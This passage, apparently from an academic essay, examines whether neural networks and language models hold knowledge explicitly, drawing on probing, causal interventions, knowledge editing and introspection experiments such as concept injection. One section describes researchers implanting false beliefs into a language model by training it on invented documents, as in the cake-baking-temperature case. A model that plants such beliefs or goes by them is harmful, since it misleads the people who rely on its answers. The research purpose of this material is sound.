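| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights gets all four cases right. Some choices get three right. For example, the score x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is wrong only when both units are 1.

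Now add a third unit, x₃, equal to the product x₁x₂. It is 1 only when both of the others are. The score

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.5

is −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 in the four cases, so the probe now gets them all right. Yet the third unit added no information. If the four cases are equally likely, the first two units already carry one bit about the exclusive-or, which is all there is to know about it. The third unit only made that bit cheaper to read.

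This resembles redescription in some ways. The original units remain, and a relation between them now has its own state, much as a child at E1 has a state for what two uses of *un* share. The new unit leaves out detail, because we can't tell from a product of 0 which unit was 0. Dennett describes a similar simplification outside the head, in which someone searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key puts a check mark on each box after looking inside, and from then on only has to look for the mark.

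But an extra unit makes no difference to a network unless something uses its output. Any network that learns exclusive-or must also form such a combination of inputs in its hidden units to get the answer right. If that counted as redescription, a network would redescribe its knowledge while first learning the procedure, and no knowledge would count as Level I. Karmiloff-Smith's theory requires the combination to become available to processes other than the one that produced it.

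Steiner objected that Kirsh and others who define explicitness by ease of use have defined access rather than representation. For example, the visual system may represent a feature of a scene with a distinct state that only one later process can use. Under an account based on wide and easy use, this feature would not be explicit, but knowledge stored in connection weights could be, even while the person isn't using it, if it is easy to retrieve. Steiner instead requires a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying the content, though it may share parts with other structures. *Explicitness with psychological ground* proposes a compromise that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

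The objection is a good reason to treat representation and access as separate questions. Kirsh's criterion is still useful for access, as long as we specify which process reads the information. A linear probe measures how easily an outside observer can extract the information, which may differ from how easily the network's own later layers can do so.

### A robot that turns left, then right

Chaix-Eichel, Dagar and colleagues (2022), in *From implicit learning to explicit representations*, trained a network to steer a simulated robot through a figure-eight maze, turning left and right alternately at the same junction. Eight sensors measured the distance to the walls and fed 1,400 randomly connected units. Training adjusted only the weights from these units and the sensors to the steering output. Classifiers given the 1,400 activations predicted the next turn perfectly. Two classifiers given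 only the sensor readings were right 57% and 43% of the time, close to chance.

The comparison with the sensors is a control that makes it unlikely that the classifiers were just reading the next turn from what the robot could currently sense. Only accuracy on new examples counts, because with 1,400 activations and at most 900 examples, a weighted sum can usually fit any labels, even random ones. The new examples should come from different laps, because the activations hardly change from one moment to the next. With language models, researchers can also train a probe on arbitrary labels, giving each word a label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If the probe learns these labels easily, it is good at memorising, so its success with the real labels is less impressive.

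Another control is to probe a network before training. In the maze, the 1,400 activations depended only on the sensor readings and the random connections, and training changed neither directly. If the researchers had pushed the untrained robot along the same path, the classifiers should have predicted its next turn just as well, so a perfect score doesn't show that the network has learned to alternate.

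We also can't tell from the score what the activations represent. On this path, a robot that is about to turn left has always just turned right, so a classifier for the last turn would have done equally well. To separate memory of one turn from preparation for the next, the researchers would need laps that broke this pattern.

The trained network could not produce such laps. It needed the information in its activations to choose a turn but could use it only to alternate, which fits knowledge at Level I. Chaix-Eichel and colleagues then trained a second version with two extra inputs, one signalling a left turn and the other a right turn. This version could follow other sequences, such as two turns one way and then two the other. They interpret the result as a step from implicit to explicit rules, but the signals specified each turn, so the robot could follow them without any access to what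 the first network had learned about alternating.

### Answers that language models recognise but do not produce

Language models raise the same question about facts such as who wrote a book. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether three models had more factual knowledge in their internal states than in their outputs. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if the model had never given it. They then formed every possible pair of a right and a wrong answer and measured

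K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

Scoring answers at random would give a K of about 0.5. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores, based only on the model's output probabilities: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of outputting "True" when prompted to judge whether the answer was correct. For the internal score, they applied a linear probe to the model's activations after it had processed the question together with a candidate answer.

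For example, they asked Google's Gemma 2, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
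| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

This one example could be luck, since a random ranking of the six answers would put the two correct ones on top one time in 15. But the probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. If the best external score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, a probe with a K 40% higher would rank 70% correctly. The gain was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

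For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the reference answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 separate questions, chose the best layer with a further set, and checked that the training questions didn't give away the test answers. They trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, so that it would learn to detect correctness and not the facts themselves. For each training question, they paired the model's correct first choice with a wrong answer it had sampled. The probe might therefore have learned to recognise the answers the model tended to give. That can't explain its success with answers the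 model never gave, so these cases are the strongest part of the evidence.

The comparison still favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained for these four kinds of question and the external scores were not. Under the researchers' definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if the internal score beats every possible external score, but they tried only three. A trained combination of external scores might have closed part of the gap.

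Part of the gap also closed when the model checked an answer instead of producing one. The probability of "True" was the best external score in every comparison, and it largely accounts for Llama's small gap. Some of this knowledge is therefore available when the model checks answers but not when it produces them. The probe had a similar advantage, because it read the model's state after the model was given a candidate answer. Similarly, people often recognise a name they could not recall. The result shows that the model's state differs between right and wrong answers when it is given them, but not that the right answer was already present while the model was generating a response.

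The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, and the gap varied fourfold among them, so today's much more capable models may not show a similar gap. The experiment does show that a language model's outputs can understate what a simple probe can recover from its activations. "Hidden" here differs from "implicit" because it describes who can access the information, not which aspects of a fact the model represents.

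### Property, binding and truth

Of the aspects that Dienes and Perner's steps specify, the property is the easiest for a probe to look for. A probe that detects whether a text mentions Paris shows that the network's activations differ when it does. But the property is explicit only if those activations also have the function of indicating Paris. Decoding alone doesn't establish that function, because information can be decodable before a network has learned anything, as in the maze robot.

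To find predication, a probe has to recover which individual has which property. Researchers on language models call this binding. Suppose a model reads sentences like "Anna and Ben live in Paris and Rome respectively", in which either name and either city may come first. Let x₁ be 1 when Ben comes first and x₂ be 1 when Rome comes first. Anna lives in Rome when exactly one of them is 1, so her city is the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂. A network with units only for the order of the names and the order of the cities has all the information about who lives where, but a linear probe can't read it from those units. If a linear probe succeeds on a later layer, the network has combined the two orders into something closer to "Anna lives in Rome".

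That would still not establish predication. The network might have a single unstructured state for "Anna-in-Rome" that shares no part with "Ben-in-Rome" or "Anna-in-Paris". The linear probe for the board game Othello has the same limitation. It recovered the contents of each square but used different weights for each one, so the researcher identified the square by choosing the weights. The evidence for predication would be stronger if a probe trained on some combinations of people and cities also worked for new ones, and if the network's later layers used the same parts in each combination.

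The Volvo example also leaves binding uncertain, because it varies the answers but not the question. A probe could rank the Volvo answers highly just because they repeat a word in the question. Gekhman and colleagues also found the probe's advantage on questions about spouses and authors, where the answer is less likely to share a word with the question. A more direct test would pair the same answers with a question about the B58 engine and check whether the BMW answers ranked highest.

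Gekhman and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which probes distinguished true statements from false ones, or right answers from wrong ones. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, and statements score higher the further they lie along it. But Gekhman and colleagues warn that such a probe may be detecting uncertainty, since a model can be unsure of a false answer without knowing the true one. They also note that probing a model and questioning it directly don't always give the same result. Ranking many answers to the same question is a better test of factual knowledge because general uncertainty about the topic affects all the answers.

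Ranking is less suitable for finding factuality, though. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%. With a cutoff of 50%, all six answers would count as wrong, including both correct ones. A perfect K requires only that right answers score higher than wrong ones for the same question, but a mark of factuality would need to mean the same thing across questions.

To make factuality explicit, a language model's state would also have to separate facts from pretence and supposition. A test could use a story in which Rome is the capital of France, so that "the capital is Rome" is correct within the story and "the capital is Paris" is not. A probe whose score only followed what fitted the preceding text would be detecting consistency. The model's state would have to distinguish what is true in the story from what is true in the world, and some process would have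 to treat the two differently.

### Is decodability necessary or sufficient?

An aspect can be explicit only if it is decodable in some way, because network states that don't vary with the aspect at all can't have the function of indicating it. An ideal decoder with enough data should therefore find some trace of every explicit aspect.

Linear decodability is a stronger condition and harder to justify as a necessary one, because later layers can extract information by combining many weighted sums, as they must to solve exclusive-or. Its supporters can argue that each unit starts by computing a weighted sum, so information that a weighted sum can't extract isn't yet in a usable form. But a failed linear probe shows at most that a single later unit couldn't read the information in one step.

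The argument that linear decodability is enough to make a fact explicit relies on Kirsh. If one weighted sum recovers a fact, any process connected to those activations could use it with very little computation, and this may be all that "explicit" needs to mean. However, the network may never use the fact. Steiner likewise distinguishes information that is accessible from information that a system has accessed. The second network that bet on digits had easy access to the first one's hidden units, but this gave the first network no new ability.

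Decodability is even less helpful for telling Karmiloff-Smith's levels apart. Hinton's network and the maze robot both had decodable states, but neither could use them for more than one task. An analyst may be able to see the parts of a Level I procedure clearly, because the level is defined by what the rest of the system can do with those parts. A verbal answer doesn't establish a higher level either. A language model can answer a question in words because the answer appeared often in its training text, which is no more evidence of redescription than a pupil's ability to recite an arithmetic principle.

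Probes could still test one part of her theory that is hard to test in children. She held that an E1 representation is a simplified copy of a procedure and that the original procedure survives. Researchers could apply the same probes at many points in a network's training and check whether a new set of activations appears after the network has mastered a task. They could also check whether relations between parts are easier to read in the new activations, and whether fine details are harder to read there but still available in the original ones. Brook and others have built networks with redescription in mind, but finding this pattern in a network not designed to produce it would be much better evidence that success can lead to recoding. Researchers would then have to alter the new activations and see which of the network's abilities changed.

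## Changing an internal state: can intervention assign a level?

To find out which abilities depend on an internal state, researchers have to change it. Intervention suits Karmiloff-Smith's levels better than decoding does, because a Level I procedure runs only as a whole, whereas at E1 other processes can use its parts. She also warned that a child who seems to have generalised a rule may hold many identical procedures, one for each use. Correct answers can't distinguish these cases, but changing a shared representation should affect every use, while changing a duplicate should affect only one.

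### One fact and six answers

Suppose a system can answer six questions about Marta, who lives in Oslo. An experimenter finds an internal state that seems to encode her home city and replaces that state with the one for Lima.

| Question | Original answer | Answer if she lived in Lima |
|---|---|---|
| Which city does Marta live in? | Oslo | Lima |
| Which country does she live in? | Norway | Peru |
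| What currency does she pay her rent in? | Kroner | Soles |
| What language are the street signs in? | Norwegian | Spanish |
| Is January in summer or winter there? | Winter | Summer |
| Are her clocks ahead of London's or behind? | Ahead | Behind |

If all six answers change to those in the last column, the six tasks share a state that carries the fact. If each task has its own state, and changing that state alters only that task's answer, the system has six separate procedures.

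The new answers have to be correct, not just different, because damage could also change all six. A damaged system that answered at random would get both of the last two questions right one time in four, but it would hardly ever answer "Peru" or "soles". The experimenter also needs questions whose answers should stay the same, such as Marta's age, to check that the intervention didn't turn the state for "Marta" into the state for somebody else who lives in Lima. That would change all six answers even if a separate procedure produced each one from her name, but it would probably change the answer about her age too.

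A positive result is more informative than a negative one. A change that alters only the answer about currency may have been made after the other five tasks had already received the shared fact. The system may also keep a second copy of the fact that makes up for the change. An experimenter can therefore conclude that the procedures are separate only after searching widely for a shared state and not finding one.

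In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, recoding copies a procedure and leaves the original in place, which complicates the test. If the system learned to name the currency first and later recoded what it had learned, changing the copy might alter the five newer answers but not the currency answer. If this split appeared only after the system had mastered the first task, it would be better evidence of redescription than a change in all six answers. A system that learned all six tasks together could share the fact among them from the start, without recoding anything.

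### Davies's tacit knowledge

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a similar test in 1990 for what he called tacit knowledge. Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. In his sense, a system knows a rule explicitly if it stores and consults the rule, and merely conforms to the rule if its outputs fit. Conformity is easy, since a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. W. V. Quine had asked how anyone could tell which of several fitting rules guides a speaker who can state none of them. On Davies's account, one could tell by looking for the causes of the behaviour inside the system.

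He set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs stand for something, as words do.
- **Causal systematicity:** when several input-output pairs form a pattern, one mechanism helps to produce them all. Davies called it a "causal common factor".
- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs in the pattern share a physical property that makes them engage this mechanism.

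Budding illustrates the second condition with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. One version uses the same mechanism to complete every sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". Another has memorised each sentence separately. The two versions give identical answers, but changing the mechanism in the first changes the answer to every Eiffel Tower sentence, while a change in the second changes only one answer.

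Davies thought that networks with distributed representations could not meet the third condition. Their pattern of activation for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases may share no property that engages the same mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar. Language models encode words with related meanings as similar patterns, which can lead to the same processing. This is plausible, but similar patterns at the input don't guarantee a common mechanism later on, so her case depends on interventions.

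She relies on experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues located and edited facts in a language model. They disrupted its activations until it gave the wrong answer, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. The results pointed to the middle layers. They then altered weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model usually gave the new location even when the prompt was reworded, and most unrelated facts were unchanged.

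Budding considers this compelling but preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. She also reports that Peter Hase and colleagues could edit facts roughly as well at other locations. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model normally stores the fact where the researchers edited it.

### Between Level I and E1

Different wordings of one question are a narrow test, because a single routine for naming a landmark's city could handle all of them. That routine would contain a common cause of the kind Davies required, but it could still be at Level I, because the rest of the system might have no access to its parts. If the same change also altered answers about the local language and currency, the fact would be less tied to one routine, as E1 requires.

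Tacit knowledge therefore doesn't correspond to a single level. Davies defined it relative to a pattern of inputs and outputs, which may be narrow or broad. If a child has separate routines for the two meanings of *un*, the two uses have no common cause, though each use may have a single cause across all the nouns its routine covers.

A broad common cause is not enough for E1, because at that level processes can also compare pieces of knowledge. One state could supply Marta's city to six tasks without any process comparing it with another city. A test for E1 should therefore include a question about a relation, such as whether Marta and her sister live in the same place, and the answer should change when either woman's city does.

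Some philosophers have doubted that tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. One reason Budding mentions is that speakers use it mostly in particular circumstances, such as forming sentences, while they can use a belief in many more. This limited use of tacit knowledge is close to Level I.

### Swapping states between two inputs

The test with Marta requires the experimenter to know what the state for Lima looks like. An interchange intervention avoids this requirement by copying in a state that the same network produces when it processes a different input. Researchers use such swaps to test causal abstraction, the claim that a simpler causal model describes the network.

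Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. A simple model of the task is:

B₁ = 1 if the first pair matches, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if the second pair matches, otherwise 0

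Answer = "yes" if B₁ = B₂, otherwise "no"

To test whether a network works this way, a researcher would:

1. choose a part of the network that might carry B₂
2. run the network on one input, the source, and record the state of that part
3. run it on another input, the base, but replace the state of that part with the recorded one
4. make the same replacement in the simple model, and compare the two answers.

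| | First pair | Second pair | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Two diamonds | A smile and a frown | 1 | 0 | No |
| Source | A diamond and a square | Two smiles | 0 | 1 | No |
| Base with B₂ from the source | Two diamonds | A smile and a frown | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The simple model predicts that the network will now answer "yes", even though the correct answer to each input on its own is "no". The network could not produce this result by copying the source's answer. The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. Guessing would give about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task.

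A variable may be spread over several units. Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network in which two units together represent B₁. If the numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the first two objects, the units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both values are zero if the objects match, and one is positive if they don't.

Trained networks are usually less tidy. Suppose that two units, a and b, carry one variable in their sum and another in their difference:

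| | a | b | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Source | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Base with the source's sum | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Copying unit a alone would change both variables. To change only the sum, the researcher converts the activations into sums and differences, makes the swap and converts them back. The conversion function is called an alignment map, and this one is linear because it computes only weighted sums. *Addressing divergent representations* discusses the further risk that the network may never reach the resulting state (here 6 and 4) by itself.

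Researchers rarely know the right map in advance, so they train one. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the map until the swaps produce the answers the simple model predicts. They then measure accuracy on new swaps, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. In earlier work on the task with two pairs, Geiger and other colleagues found no separate groups of units for B₁ and B₂ in a trained network, but a linear map was enough to reveal both variables.

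### A map that fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. They proved that some map will then match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as sentences do.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
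3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
5. The network does the task correctly.

An unrestricted map can work roughly like a lookup table. Each state identifies its input, so the map can assign that state the values the algorithm would have for that input. After a swap, the map can turn the new combination of values into a state that leads to the required answer. The algorithm may then be in the map rather than the network.

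A small circuit that Geiger and colleagues describe illustrates the problem. It has one unit for whether the first pair matches and another for the final answer, but none for the second pair. An observer can work out B₂ because the second pair matches exactly when the two units agree. The observer can then "change B₂" while keeping B₁ the same by flipping the final answer. Every such swap will succeed, although the circuit never computes B₂ as a separate step.

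Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on a small network that had learned the task with two pairs. Linear maps became much less accurate at the third layer, but more flexible maps, which were themselves neural networks, were almost perfect at every layer. The most flexible maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

They repeated the test with language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records the order of the names. Flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but a flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line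 with the model's performance.

These results cover a case that the theorem does not, because networks with random weights violate its fifth assumption. The results show that a successful intervention alone does not establish that a network uses an algorithm. A powerful probe raises the same problem, since it may compute a property that the network never computes.

However, when Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited set of examples.

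### Restricting the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They even grant that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives a researcher full control over the network's answers. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. If a child solves the task by comparing each pair, we would expect the child to manage with arrows that point up or down as well as with faces, but we could predict nothing about arrows from a lookup table of faces.

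This is a good reply, but it doesn't determine which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues favour maps that pick out states the network uses, and suggest that this may partly justify linear maps. But they also cite small networks that store sequences in a non-linear form, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. For assigning levels, it seems reasonable to start with a simple map and trust it only if it works on new kinds of input and fails on the same network with random weights.

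Linear maps can fail, which makes their successes more informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to find where a model represents the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic. The researchers trained a linear map on 1,024 pairs of problems for each of two versions of a model. On 64 new pairs, swapping the supposed carry gave the predicted answer once for one version and eight times for the other. Accuracy was also below 10% on the training pairs, so poor generalisation was not the only problem. The models might encode the carry in a non-linear form or at a layer the researchers did not check, or they might have no single state for it.

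An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method that swaps states between every pair of inputs in a sample, in both directions, and groups the inputs whose states can be swapped successfully. Applied to people's home cities, the method might show that swaps succeed when both cities are in Europe but fail when they are on different continents. The system would then share the fact across tasks for only some people.

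### Do edited facts carry over to related questions?

Researchers who edit facts in language models run something like the test with Marta on a large scale. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of an edit that assigns the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then give the new sibling's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. It should also name the new sibling when the question refers to Prince as "Prince Roger Nelson" or as the founder of Paisley Park Records. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

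Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both kinds of effect. On GPT-J, an older model, five editing methods changed an average of 63% of the related facts that should have changed, but also disturbed 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. On an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, all ten methods got the edited fact right at least 94% of the time, but answered only 37% to 58% of two-step questions correctly. These figures overstate what editing the main fact alone would achieve, because Huang and colleagues also gave every method related facts to edit.

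The edits may be at fault, so these results don't establish that the models have a separate procedure for each question. An edit might change what the model retrieves when it processes "Prince" at an early layer. If the question refers to him only as the founder of Paisley Park Records, the model may not identify him as Prince until a later layer, where the old fact is still available. The edits also fall well short of Harding's requirement that an intervention leave everything else unchanged.

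The way researchers insert a fact affects how far it spreads. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) trained a second network to adjust the updates to a language model so that the model could reason with new facts as well as repeat them. This nearly doubled accuracy on difficult multi-step questions. The advantage shrank substantially for people, places and relations absent from the second network's training data, so that network may have learned specific links between facts and their consequences.

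Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used questions more distantly related to the implanted fact. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Direct edits to the weights rarely affected such tasks. Further training on 40,000 invented documents often did, and the model's answers usually still supported the false fact when challenged. Stating the fact in the prompt also affected many tasks, but the model's answers often stopped supporting it when challenged.

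The documents' success doesn't establish that the model stores one shared fact. They covered the false claim in many contexts, so they could have taught many separate procedures. The budget estimates make separate procedures less likely, since few of the documents would have had reason to discuss a bakery's maintenance costs. A stricter test would be to change one internal state in the trained model back to 350°F and see whether the oven code, the safety rules and the budget all changed with it.

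Training on documents that stated one of the false facts, that gravity follows an inverse cube law, had a more uneven effect. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The model may have kept both the false law and the correct one and used them for different tasks. Either way, a single label such as "explicit" would not describe its knowledge of gravity well.

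### One process or many, and conscious access

Geiger and colleagues require that a representation carry information the system uses, and that it can be wrong. An intervention, unlike a probe, can test whether the system uses the information, and it can also create a misrepresentation. If a researcher shows a network two smiling faces and inserts the state for "different", the network should answer that the faces do not match.

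However, six changed answers don't imply six processes. The system might look up Marta's city and pass it to one process that answers any question about any city, in which case only that process would use the fact about Marta. To count the processes, researchers would also have to intervene on the routes from the state to the answers. If disabling one set of components stopped the change from affecting the answers about country and currency, and disabling another stopped it from affecting the answers about season and clocks, at least two processes would be using the state. The count would still depend partly on how finely the researchers divided the network, especially in a language model that produces every answer by predicting the next word.

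A state can also pass the causal test without being conscious. If an experimenter could change the "butter" state in Dienes and Perner's example to "cheese", the viewer's list of dairy products should change too, but the viewer would still report seeing no word.

Adding a spoken answer to the test would not solve this, because the answer "Marta lives in Lima" also depends on the fact. On Dienes and Perner's account, an experimenter would need to change the person's representation of knowing the fact without changing their representation of the fact itself. The person should then deny knowing where Marta lives but still name the right currency when asked to guess.

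## Language models describing their own states: attitude and self

A language model can output "I know that Marta lives in Oslo" without representing that it knows anything. People often write such sentences, and training on their writing teaches a model when to use them. For the attitude of knowing to be explicit in Dienes and Perner's sense, the model needs both a state that carries the information and a state whose function is to indicate that the model has it. Researchers have looked for such states by changing a model's activations and checking whether its statements about itself change to match.

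### What a self-report can depend on

Some true self-descriptions are learned in training. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, because its training included that description. It may also infer things about itself from its own output. If an intervention makes a model mention bread in every sentence, the model can use the conversation so far to answer that it seems obsessed with bread.

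Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, excludes both kinds of report. He works at the AI company Anthropic, and counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description of the internal state is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
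- **Internality:** the influence does not pass through the model's own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers a fact about its state and does not merely turn the state into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. If a researcher stimulates units that make the word "love" more likely, a model asked for its thoughts may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" without internally representing that it has a thought about love. Lindsey did not demonstrate metacognitive representations directly, but he designed questions that a model could not answer just by naming the concept.

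Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that accurate reports alone could establish this criterion. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a set size. The rule would be accurate and grounded, yet it would not monitor the state as such. They therefore want evidence about how the model produces the report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's decision and its report on that decision share computation. Shared computation would support grounding, though two answers on the same topic may share it just because both require processing the topic.

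Dienes and Perner's account is more permissive about inference. On their account, a viewer who infers that "butter" was the word on the screen because it came to mind easily does represent an attitude. By the same standard, a model could make an attitude explicit by inferring it from its own answers. But its report would then be no better evidence about its internal states than the conclusions of anyone else who read those answers.

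### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

In early experiments in 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from records of it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information its behaviour did not reveal.

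However, it might have done so without representing any of its states. As Singh and colleagues point out, a model can predict its answer to a question by running the same computation it would use to answer. Song and colleagues offered a different explanation, which Lindsey summarises. Models predict other models better the more similar they are, and a model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond what this similarity would produce.

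They also tested models' knowledge of language. A model assigns a probability to every sentence, and these probabilities reflect what it has learned about grammar. If a model could consult its probabilities, its stated judgements about which sentences are grammatical should fit them better than they fit other models' probabilities. The judgements showed no such advantage. A model could therefore give "the dog ran off" a higher probability than an ungrammatical version and also judge it correct, but base that judgement on what people have written about grammar.

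Another of their experiments was about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that models' reports of their temperature followed the style of the text they had written, and that a different model could infer the setting just as well from the same text.

Labels that researchers derive from a model's activations may be predictable from the text alone. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label computed from the model's activations, and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that probes could predict some of these labels equally well from the words' initial encodings, before the network had processed them in context. When they scrambled the link between other labels and meaning, the model's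 accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the most common label.

Models' reports of dispositions they were trained to have are harder to explain this way. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky decisions, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly generated weights for each option's attributes. The models could report these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from ordinary text.

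These reports depend on something the training changed, but they may not involve monitoring a decision as it happens. Plunkett and colleagues accepted that the models might have stored facts about themselves. Training might also have made everything to do with risk more prominent, affecting both the choices and the self-description. Researchers could check this by asking the same model to describe a stranger's attitude to risk. If it also called the stranger risk-seeking, its self-description would be weak evidence of how it represents itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that models can have privileged access to their own states in certain tasks, but not universally or reliably.

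### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey set the internal state himself, which gave him more control. He obtained a pattern for "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, he added the bread pattern to its activations.

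A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would do that only about 5% of the time, so lucky guesses can't explain a 20% success rate.

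Lindsey also tested other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injection makes any "yes" more likely | Inject during unrelated questions whose answer is "no" | No increase in "yes" |
| Answering "yes" gives the model a chance to talk about the concept | Invite it to discuss any concept after answering "no" | Detection still 18% |
| Any disturbance has the same effect | Inject random patterns | Detection in 9 of 100 trials, at a much greater strength |

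The model still failed to report most injections. In one trial with the pattern for "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept influenced its words much as an unseen "butter" influences a list of dairy products. The model also needed to know about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 injections led to an answer that suggested awareness of the concept.

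In another experiment, Lindsey asked a model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, replaced its answer with a random word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually answered that it was an accident. When he injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the activations for the earlier sentence, they more often answered that they had meant it, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the substituted word did not have this effect, and injecting an unrelated concept had less effect. The answers therefore depended on the model's processing before the word appeared as well as on the text.

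### Detecting a change without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B reported 32%, counting only coherent answers. Neither gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 and 50 trials without an injection. The models were much worse at naming the concept: at best, Qwen named about 14% and Llama about 13%.

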